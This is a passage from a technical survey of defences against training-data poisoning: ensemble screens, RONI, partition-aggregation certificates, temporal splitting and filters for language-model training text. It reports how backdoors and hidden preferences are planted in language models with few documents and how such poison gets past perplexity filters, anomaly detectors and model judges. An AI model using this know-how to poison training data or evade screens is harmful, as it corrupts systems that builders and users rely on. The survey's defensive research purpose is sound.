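In Cretu and colleagues' remedy, each site trains a second model on the packets its own vote rejected and sends that model to the other sites, which use it to recheck the packets they kept. To defeat this, an attacker would have to poison all the participating sites over the same period.

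### Training with and without the suspect data

Another way to use several models is to measure how a sample affects the learner. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) call this "reject on negative impact", or RONI, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They were defending SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its users' mail which words suggest spam. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter trains on them as spam and becomes more likely to treat legitimate messages with the same words as spam. When such emails made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

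RONI tests each new email as follows:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from the stored mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more test emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with five different draws, and reject the new email if the average damage is too great.

Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught all the attack emails and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The small training sets probably helped, because a single email can noticeably change a filter trained on 21 emails but hardly affects one trained on 10,000.

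RONI failed against focused attacks, which target a single future message. For example, a company might send spam containing the names and products of a rival, so that the filter later blocks the rival's bid. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message and added 300 attack emails to a mailbox of 5,000 changed the message's classification 60% of the time. Because the target message has not arrived yet, the damage may not show up in the 50 test emails. Shafahi and colleagues' poisoned fish image would probably also pass RONI, since it barely changed the learner's accuracy on other images.

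Testing samples individually is also slow. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, test them in groups that share a source, such as a sensor or a user account. They assume that the record of each sample's source is secure and that an attacker controls only some sources. For each source, they train one model on all the untrusted data and another on the data without that source, then compare the two on a trusted set. If the model does better without the source, they discard all the data from that source. Grouping reduces the number of models to train and makes poison easier to detect, because poisoned samples have a larger effect together.

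The experiment simulated devices that each sent 50 samples, with compromised devices sending only poison. The learner had to tell two classes apart, so guessing would score 50%. The figures are the learner's accuracy after each treatment. "Calibrated RONI" is an improved version of Nelson and colleagues' method.

| Compromised devices | All poison removed | No screen | Calibrated RONI | Grouping by source |
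|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |

With only 10% of the devices compromised, grouping did worse than no screen. Wrongly rejecting a source discards everything it sent. Baracaldo and colleagues' follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, therefore adds a calibration step. Over 20 trials, it measures how much accuracy changes when the model trains with and without groups of trusted samples. The method then discards a source only if its effect exceeds the average change by more than one standard deviation. With 300 trusted samples and 100 per device, it still improved the learner when 70% of the devices were compromised.

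The method can also run without trusted data. The builder puts part of each source's data in a training set and the rest in a test set, and removes a source from both when judging it. Otherwise a poisoned source can seem to improve accuracy, because training on its poison helps the model match the poison in the test set. In a small simulation, removing the poison from the training set alone lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poison left in the test set now counted as errors. Removing it from both sets raised the accuracy to 93%.

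One poisoned source can still hide another. Suppose device A sends poison that shifts the boundary between the classes, and device B sends mislabelled points that lie between the old boundary and the new one. If the builder removes A, the boundary moves back, and the model's correct answers on B's points count as errors because the labels are false. In the researchers' example, removing A lowered the measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, so A looked clean. The builder can still detect B from its own points, and can recheck every source after each discovery. The number of models to train then grows with the square of the number of sources. Without trusted data, the method stopped helping once 25% of the devices were compromised.

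Grouping by source suits web images because each comes with the name of its host domain. But the comparison detects only damage to overall accuracy. An attacker who buys a few expired domains may control enough images for a targeted attack but far too few to lower accuracy noticeably.

### Whether models fail on the same samples

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three detectors of adversarial examples that other researchers had designed separately. The first was Metzen and colleagues' branch. The second was Gong and colleagues' separate network, trained on original and altered images. The third was Feinman and colleagues' check of whether an image's vector in the last hidden layer lay where clean images usually lie. The combined detector flagged an image if any of the three did.

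The attacker in this test knew all three detectors. He et al. merged them with the classifier into one network with an extra class, "altered", which won whenever any detector fired. They then used a standard attack to search for images that the merged network put in a wrong class other than "altered". The attack always succeeded. The average change to the image, measured as a straight-line distance, was 0.11 with no detector and 0.18 with all three, which is still too small to see.

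They also attacked each detector separately and tested the resulting images on the others.

| Images made to fool | Also fooled Gong's detector | Also fooled Metzen's | Also fooled Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector added almost nothing to the other two, since it missed over 90% of the images that fooled either of them. Gong's and Metzen's detectors each caught about half of the images that fooled the other, when the attacker knew of only one.

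Ensembles whose members were chosen to complement each other did little better. Feature squeezing compares a classifier's answers on an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the answers differ too much. Compared with getting past the colour reduction alone, fooling the combination took 23% more distortion on MNIST and less distortion on CIFAR-10.

*ATHENA* (2020) supports using larger committees. It trains each member classifier on a differently transformed copy of the data, for example with the images rotated. The researchers found it hard to pick two or three transformations that worked against every attack, but their results suggested that many diverse ones could complement each other. *ATHENA* combines its members' answers into a prediction, so it doesn't show how many poisons such a committee would catch.

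The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

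Voting gains little when models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Mixing different kinds of model is the obvious response, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it. They used a standard formula for how often two models make the same mistake, which also applies to two screens that each miss some poison:

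$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + \rho\,\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

*a* and *b* are the two screens' miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. *ρ* is 0 when the errors are independent and, if the miss rates are equal, 1 when the errors are identical. If each screen misses 20% of the poisons, the share missed by both is 4% when *ρ* is 0 and 20% when *ρ* is 1.

Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of language models to judge whether statements were true, and read the answers from the models' activations. Pairing models from different families lowered *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26. For the two screens, that would reduce the share of poisons missed by both from 9.8% to 8.2%. The measured effect was smaller. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell by less than one percentage point, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. They also cite Kohli's finding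 that a panel of nine leading models, acting as judges, provides about as much information as two independent votes.

Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built for decision-making made correlated errors, and that running one after the other gained little.

None of these language-model studies tested poisoned data, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for data screens. Better examples of useful variety come from screens that use different evidence. TraceGuard, for example, uses phrase frequency and neighbour disagreement, and each caught most of the poison that the other missed.

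### Small models that learn only the trigger

Some committees use deliberately poor classifiers. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) trains small networks of one or two convolutional layers on the suspect data, without any trusted samples. A simple trigger is easier to learn than what a cat looks like, so a network of the right size learns the trigger and does badly on ordinary images. The images it classifies most confidently are likely to be poisoned.

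The method works on one class at a time:

1. Train a small network on the whole suspect dataset and take the 20 images of the class that it classifies correctly with the most confidence.
2. Find the pixel that most affects the network's answer on those 20 images. Compare its effect there with its effect on the images the network is least confident about. If a statistical test finds a clear difference, treat the class as suspicious.
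3. Look for pixels that strongly affect the answer and vary little across the 20 images. A fixed trigger looks the same in every image, while the background changes. The average image at those pixels is the candidate trigger.
4. Paste the candidate onto images of other classes. If too few of them switch to the suspicious class, drop the candidate.
5. Train a small detector to recognise the trigger, using images with and without it, and run it over the dataset.

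The network must be large enough to learn the trigger but too small to learn the ordinary images as well. Aseervatham and colleagues therefore ran steps 1 to 4 with three networks of different sizes. They suggest a majority vote, which calls a class poisoned when at least half of the networks find a trigger in it. In their experiments, they used the "any" rule, under which one network is enough, to miss fewer poisoned classes. Step 4 reduces the risk of false alarms under this rule, since a false candidate trigger should fail to change the network's answers. If several networks find a trigger, the method keeps the one from the network that combines low accuracy on ordinary images with a high attack success rate.

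They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of Tiny ImageNet with triggers that ranged from opaque to 90% transparent. The table gives average F1 scores, which are high only when both precision and the catch rate are high.

| Trigger | Classes the attacker targets | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | One | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 90% transparent | One | 93.3% | 83.1% |
| Opaque | All | 93.6% | 66.5% |
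| 90% transparent | All | 56.2% | 0% |

Averaged over 80 experiments, the method scored 78.7%. The best of three rivals scored 70.8% and used ten clean images per class. The method was often still effective when the attacker targeted every class, a case SCR does not resolve, while another rival, SCAn, scored zero or close to it.

The published results do not compare the three networks with a single network, so the benefit of voting is unknown. All three rely on the trigger being small, simple and always in the same place, so a trigger that is not could get past all of them. The tests also used far more poison than a targeted attacker needs.

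### What a committee costs and when to use one

The number of models to train varies enormously between these designs.

| Design | Models to train for 50,000 samples |
|---|---|
| Label committee, as in Brodley and Friedl | 12, each on three quarters of the data |
| Time slices, as in Cretu and colleagues | 100, each on 1% of the data |
| RONI, as in Nelson and colleagues | At least 250,000, each on about 20 samples |
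| Grouping by source, as in Baracaldo and colleagues | About 1,000 if there are 1,000 sources, and up to about a million with rechecking |
| Small networks, as in Aseervatham and colleagues | Three, plus one detector for each class with a trigger |

If each member of a label committee takes as much compute to train as the learner, screening takes about nine times the compute of training the learner once. Brodley and Friedl's classifiers needed far less compute than a modern network, and a builder can run similarly light classifiers on the feature vectors of a ready-made network. Time slices add little training compute because the 100 small models together see the data only once, but every sample then needs 100 votes. Aseervatham and colleagues give no running times. Their detector networks are tiny, but Tiny ImageNet could require up to 200 of them.

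A label committee is a good choice against flipped labels, provided the builder checks how much of each rare class it removes. Time slices suit data that arrive continuously from sources an attacker can reach only briefly. Source grouping makes sense when the builder can trust the record of who sent what and mainly fears a loss of accuracy. The small networks suit data that may contain a fixed trigger when no clean samples are available. None of these designs has been shown to work against a targeted clean-label poison, and a builder would do better to use the compute for a screen like SAGE.

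Before adding a second screen, a builder can plant known poisons and count how many each screen misses and how many both miss. If each misses 20% but only 5% get past both, the second screen catches most of what the first misses. If 18% get past both, the second screen mostly adds false alarms.

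## Training many models on separate parts of the data

Screening will miss some poisoned samples, and a targeted attack may need only a few. The alternative is to let every sample in and limit the damage each one can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set so that each sample reaches only one of many models, and uses the models' vote as the final prediction. Cretu and colleagues' scheme instead used the vote to choose training data for a final detector.

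### How the guarantee works

Deep Partition Aggregation, or DPA, has three steps:

1. Assign each sample to one of *k* parts with a hash, which is a fixed calculation on the sample. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by *k* and use the remainder.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Run every model on a new input and return the class with the most votes.

The hash must depend only on the sample. If it used the sample's position in the dataset, inserting one sample could move all the later ones into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each part and fix the random seed. Every model whose part contains no tampered sample is then exactly what it would have been without the attack.

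An attacker who plants *m* samples can therefore change at most *m* votes. In the worst case, each changed vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the leader has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer cannot change as long as

$$n_1 - n_2 > 2m$$

Suppose 250 models vote 150 to 60, with the other 40 votes scattered over other classes. The lead is 90, so the leader stays at least two votes ahead after 44 planted samples, but 45 could produce a tie at 105. DPA settles ties in favour of the class with the lower number in the dataset's class list, so the leader still wins after 45 planted samples if it has the lower number, and after 44 if it does not. A deleted sample counts the same as a planted one. An altered sample counts as two changes, because the attacker has removed one sample and inserted another, possibly into a different part.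 The leader therefore still wins after 22 altered samples in either case.

The guarantee holds for any kind of poison, even if the attacker knows the whole design. It also applies to data that are already poisoned. For example, if the data contain 44 planted samples and the vote is 150 to 60, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since the guarantee covers only whether poison changed it.

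### Why harder datasets get weaker guarantees

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly no matter which training samples are planted or deleted, up to a given number. The last column of the table shows how many such changes Levine and Feizi's ensembles withstood before certified accuracy fell below 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
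|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

With *k* models, the guarantee can cover at most *k*/2 changes, so adding models raises the limit. But each extra model leaves less data for the others. Fifty images can teach a model a fair amount about handwritten digits but very little about photographs of animals and vehicles. Weak models spread their votes across more classes, which shrinks the winning class's lead.

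On CIFAR-10, the best result was nine changes among 50,000 images, or 0.018% of the data. That would cover a one-image attack but not the 500 poisons in Han and colleagues' tests. Ordinary accuracy was also much lower, at 70% compared with 95% for the undefended learner in those tests, though some of the gap may come from differences between the networks.

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested DPA on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with one model to 35.9% with three and 18.3% with sixteen. They suggest estimating how many models a dataset can support by training a single model on small fractions of the data. If that model needs 100,000 images to be accurate enough, 1.28 million images can support about twelve models.

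### Later improvements

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, cut the data into smaller pieces, trained *d* times as many models, and gave each piece to *d* of them. A poisoned sample then reaches the same share of the models as before. But the builder can check how those models vote, and the attacker gains less by changing any that already vote for the runner-up, so the guarantee becomes tighter.

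Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, add a second round to DPA because it wastes the votes for minor classes. In this round, every model chooses between the two leading classes. If 30 of the 40 scattered votes in the example went to the leader, the second round would be 180 to 70, and an attacker would need about 55 changes instead of 45, provided that no other class could do better against the leader. The calculation must also cover attacks on the first round, such as getting a third class into the run-off. Rezaei and colleagues tested another version that trains several models on each part and averages their scores before the vote.

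The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, or the equivalent for Finite Aggregation.

| Method | Models trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| Run-off, 16 models per part | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 27.5% |
| Run-off, 32 models per part | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 47.6% |

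The last row needs some caution because doubling the number of models per part added 20 points at the largest attack, whereas it changed the results by less than half a point in Rezaei and colleagues' other comparisons. The run-off itself raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 4.7 points, when they added it to Finite Aggregation, but it requires no extra training.

The gain is much larger if the attacker can only flip labels. Levine and Feizi trained every model on all the images without labels, then gave each model the labels for only its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and for half the test images it would stay correct despite 392 flipped labels. This method suits a builder who trusts the images but not the annotators, since poison in the images would reach every model.

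DPA's robustness depends heavily on how well its models learn from few examples. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, DPA comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness when its models make the best possible use of their data. Improving the models may therefore help more than improving the voting rule. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) supports this for flipped labels. DPA assumes that one poisoned sample is enough to change a model's vote, but this paper calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand. It finds stronger guarantees with a few robust models than with the data split into a very large number of parts.

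Other researchers have extended the idea to graphs and to models that write text. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to graphs, where samples depend on one another, by ensuring that each link or label still falls in only one part. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) introduces a method for calculating how much poison an attacker would need to make an ensemble of text-writing models produce a particular harmful word or phrase.

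### Attacks larger than the guarantee covers

An attacker often needs several poisoned samples to change one model's prediction, so splitting the data can protect against more of them than the guarantee covers. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor in their ImageNet data by pasting a black square on random images and changing their labels. With 16 models, the guarantee covers at most eight planted samples.

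| Square | Poisoned images | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

They reason that a model needs a certain number of poisoned examples to learn a trigger, even when the poisoning rate stays the same. Splitting 1,281 poisoned images among 16 models leaves about 80 for each, too few to teach a one-pixel trigger. A large square is so easy to learn that 24 examples per model are enough.

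*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) describes a similar limit. With 15 models, targeted misclassification stayed below 1% up to a poisoning rate of 15%, then rose to 28% at a poisoning rate of 40%.

### Splitting by date

A defense that assumes a limited number of poisoned samples gives little protection if an attacker can post as many as they like. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits the attack by time instead. Its method, temporal aggregation, trains one new model in each period, such as a month, on the data that arrived in that period, and the latest *k* models vote. An attacker who adds a million samples in one month can still change only one vote.

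Suppose 24 models, each trained on a different month of data, vote on whether a headline belongs under politics or travel. The attack began no more than eight months ago, so it can have affected only the eight newest models. If the 16 older models vote 13 to 3 for politics, politics wins 13 to 11 even if all eight newer models vote for travel. For an attack that started earlier but lasted only a few months, the builder repeats this check for every run of consecutive models the attack could have affected. Each model can also train on several months of data, but then a short attack affects more models.

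Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between 2012 and 2017, in 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was 54.1% accurate. With 24 monthly models, accuracy fell slightly, and a sizeable share of the predictions were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. An attacker who adds a little poison every month for two years can reach all 24 models, as in Cretu and colleagues' tests.

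The guarantee also assumes that attackers cannot backdate samples, although they can choose when to post them. For web images, the builder should use the date of download, since an old listing may point to a new picture. The guarantee does not protect a collection downloaded all at once.

A learner that retrains regularly anyway needs little extra computation, because each update trains one model and keeps the old ones. Wang and Feizi also reduced the computation needed to run the ensemble by sharing one ready-made language model among all the voters and training only a final layer for each. The guarantee does not cover poison in the shared model, which would affect every vote.

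### Scoring samples for risk before splitting them

DPA's hash spreads poisoned samples over the models more or less at random. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, first estimate how suspicious each sample is and then decide which model receives it. They use three indicators:

- how far the sample lies from the boundary that a simple linear classifier draws between the two classes
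- how far it lies from nearby samples with the same label and from nearby samples with the other label
- how far it lies from the centre of its own class and from the centre of the other class

Each indicator marks a sample as risky or not, and the risk score is either the number of marks ("Count") or 1 if there is any mark ("Max"). Round-robin divides the samples at each risk level equally among the models. Sink sends all the samples with the highest score to one model, so that most of the poison might affect only one vote. Neither method discards samples, so false alarms don't remove good data.

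Bena and colleagues tested ensembles of 3 to 33 models on two datasets, flipping the labels of 2% to 11% of the training samples. Spambase, a dataset of emails, had 2,719 training samples after balancing, and Musk2, a dataset of molecules, had 1,525. They flipped labels in one class, such as spam, to lower recall, the share of that class that the model recognises. Without a defence, recall fell from above 0.91 on both datasets to an average of 0.785.

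They first tested routing with perfect knowledge of which samples were poisoned. On Spambase, Sink reached a recall of 0.845, compared with 0.804 for a single undefended model and 0.874 for a model trained after removing all the poison. On Musk2, the ensemble did worse than the undefended model, 0.722 against 0.793, so they dropped that dataset from the remaining tests. They attribute the poor result to the dataset's small size and the concentration of the poison in a few regions of the data.

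With the real risk scores on Spambase, the average gain in recall over the undefended model was as follows.

| Routing | Change in recall |
|---|---|
| Count with Sink | +0.020 |
| Hash (close to random) | +0.014 |
| Count with Round-robin | +0.013 |
| Max with Round-robin | +0.011 |
| Max with Sink | −0.468 |

The best risk-based version beat the hash by 0.006. Its lead was clearer at poisoning rates of 6% or more, where it achieved 59% of the gain possible with perfect knowledge, compared with 34% for the hash. At rates of 5% or less, the risk-based versions did slightly worse on average than no defence. Max with Sink probably failed because a single mark sent a sample to the one model, which left the others short of data.

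Even the small advantage may be overstated. Bena and colleagues set the indicators' cutoffs separately for each of their two attacks, which a builder could not do without knowing the attack. The indicators also resemble the attacks. One attack flipped the labels of samples near a linear classifier's boundary, and the other chose samples near the centre of the opposite class.

Risk-based routing also loses DPA's guarantee. Each sample's score depends on the rest of the training set, so one planted sample can change the scores of others and move them to different models.

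### What splitting gives up

None of these methods identifies a poisoned sample. The poison stays in the dataset, where it can harm any single model trained on it later, and the builder doesn't learn which source to block.

The builder also has to keep every model running. Wang and Feizi made each of their 16 ImageNet models narrower to save compute, which cut total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9. Classifying 50,000 images still took about six to eight times as long as with one model.

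Screening the data before splitting it preserves the ensemble's guarantee if the screen is fixed and judges each sample alone, as De-Pois does when its model and threshold are set from trusted data. Deep k-NN may weaken the guarantee because it compares samples with their neighbours, so one planted image could change which others it removes and affect several models.

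## Screening text that will train a language model

Many of the screens described so far compare a sample's label with its content, or compare the sample with others in its class, but text for a language model seldom has class labels. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of web text. In fine-tuning, a later stage, it learns from thousands of prompts with example answers. Most prompts have many good answers, so a slightly slanted reply to "tell me a story" contains no error for a screen to find.

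The other difficulty is the amount of text. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while a medium-sized language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is trained on about 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Developers filter web text heavily before pretraining, but not for poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how often pages with planted text get through the filters behind Dolma 3, a public pretraining dataset. They replaced readers' comments on crawled web pages with planted ones of about 38 words and ran the pages through the filters. Rules on length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a language check kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest, leaving 5.5% overall. With their original comments, 7.2% of pages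 survived, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment hardly affects the result.

### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poison was a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor never worked with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

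In fine-tuning, too, the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned samples hardly changed when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which made the model switch languages. Souly and colleagues left open whether such backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that pretraining poison can survive it, with a higher success rate in larger models.

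If the largest model's documents average 1,000 tokens, there are about 260 million of them. A screen with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% would remove 225 of the 250 poisons and 2.6 million clean documents, so less than 0.01% of the removed documents would be poisons. That loss is tolerable in pretraining, where ordinary filters already discard most pages. The catch rate is the harder problem, because although the remaining 25 poisons would probably be too few to plant the backdoor, an attacker who inserted 2,500 would still have 250 left.

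### What each screen measures and what it costs

| Screen | What it measures | Work per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency comparison | Words that are much more common in the suspect data than in a reference set | Counting words, with no model |
| Perplexity filter | How badly a small language model predicts the text | One pass through a small model |
| Text anomaly detector | How far the text departs from the rest of the dataset | One pass through a network, plus training the detector on the data |
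| Clustering and spectral methods | Where the text's vector lies among the others | One pass through a ready-made network, plus a calculation over the whole dataset |
| Trained classifier | Features that separate known poison from clean text | One pass through the classifier, plus training it on labelled examples |
| Influence score | How much the sample changed a model that trained on it | A forward and a backward pass, after fine-tuning a model on the suspect data |
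| Language model as judge | Whether the text meets written criteria | One or more calls to a large model |

Running a model over a text takes roughly a third of the compute of training it on the same text. Screening the whole pretraining set once with a judge as large as the model being trained would add about a third to the compute of training. A judge ten times larger would use more than three times as much compute as the training. Builders can reduce this by running the judge only on text kept by filters that use less compute.

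Fine-tuning sets are small enough for a judge to read in full, although the strongest models can still be too expensive. For *ToxScreen* (2026), a method for auditing trained models, the researchers used a model with 8 billion parameters because they considered separate calls to a Claude model for about 24,000 candidates "prohibitively expensive".

### Filters that look for unusual text

Screens that need less compute mostly assume that poison looks odd. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this assumption by running a perplexity filter on three poisoned datasets. With a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in the other two. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. In a dataset of tweets, for example, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned samples and 233 for clean ones.

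A second filter flagged samples that a model still predicted badly after training on the poisoned data. Its AUC was even worse, at 0.029 on one dataset and 0.000 on the others. An AUC near zero means the poison almost always scored lower than the clean samples, so a filter for unusually predictable text would have separated the two almost perfectly. A builder who doesn't know the attack could flag both extremes, but this would cause more false alarms.

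In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested more elaborate detectors on the kind of data that companies collect from users. They mixed 100 poisoned samples with 5,040 clean mathematics prompts and answers. This poison makes the trained model more likely to reveal other contributors' prompts.

They used three text anomaly detectors. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text, DATE trains a network on tasks made from the text itself, and SIK converts each text's vector into a simpler form that should make outliers stand out. Each detector ran on the prompts, the answers and the two together, and flagged the most unusual 2%. A language model also judged whether each pair suited the task, answered the prompt, was safe and respected privacy. The table shows F1 scores.

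| Screen | Prompts only | Answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language model as judge | – | – | 0.024 |

Five of the ten tests found no poison at all. The best, CVDD on the answers, caught 39% of the poison with a precision of 37%. The same detector caught nothing on the prompts alone, and a builder could not have known whether to screen prompts or answers. The judge caught about 4% of the poison with a precision of 1.7%, which is about as precise as picking samples at random, since 1.9% of them were poisoned. The poisoned samples were harmless and on topic, so they met the judge's criteria.

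Furukawa and Oprea may also have discarded a useful clue by removing duplicate prompts before scoring. DATE caught 40% of the poisoned prompts with a precision of 2%, and it flagged only about 100 prompts, so it must have caught two out of five. The poisoned samples apparently shared just those five distinct prompts. Counting repeated prompts would probably have exposed them, much as shared phrases helped TraceGuard, although an attacker could vary the wording.

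Removing everything that CVDD caught would have left about 60 poisoned samples. Furukawa and Oprea did not retrain a model on the filtered data, but 60 would probably be enough for the attack to work. With 50 poisoned samples, they could extract 8.8% of other people's prompts almost word for word from one of their models, up from 2.4%.

### Screens that know the attack

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether poison is easier to find for someone who knows exactly what it does. They used a fine-tuning set of about 52,000 prompts with short answers. Their poison makes a model favour one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom), but the training answers look harmless and do not mention the target.

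The study tested eleven defences on the data. Nine were screens, one rewrote every answer with another model, and one was a control that discarded 10% of the samples at random. Some of the screens had information that a real defender would lack. One word-frequency filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, and one judge received a full description of the attack, including the target. The trained classifier, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned from real poison for all four targets.

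These screens worked on older attacks. A judge caught every poisoned sample in five datasets, with a false alarm rate between 0% and 6%, though it was given information about the attack for four of them. The word-frequency filter caught all the poison in two of its three test datasets and none in the third.

Neither the word-frequency filters nor the judges caught more than 6% of the new poison. The judge without inside knowledge caught at most 1.2%, although it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. Draganov and colleagues then trained models on the data left after each defence and asked them 50 questions about their favourite things, such as their favourite religion. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

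| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Isolation forest (flags points that are easy to separate from the rest) | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
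| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Rewriting every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

With only 50 questions, differences of about ten points could be chance. Rewriting had the clearest effect. It cut the rate by half or more for three of the four targets but did not lower it for the fourth. It also helped less on the larger GPT-4.1, where the rate for Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%. The classifier removed the preference for Stalin but did not reduce the one for the United Kingdom. Graf and colleagues found similar limits in pretraining data, where rewriting removed the signal of crude attacks such as gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

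The test put the clustering and spectral methods at a disadvantage. These methods look for a minority of samples that differ from the rest, but every sample in the standard datasets was poisoned. They also used vectors from a ready-made network, not from one trained on the poisoned data. The results therefore show little about how well these methods would detect a small amount of the same poison. The informed judge and the rewriting were tested on a mixed dataset, in which half the samples were clean and the preference appeared only after a trigger, and the backdoor survived both.

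Every example in a dataset could plausibly be poisoned. A company might buy a whole fine-tuning set from one supplier, or generate it with a model that someone has tampered with.

### Scoring samples by their influence

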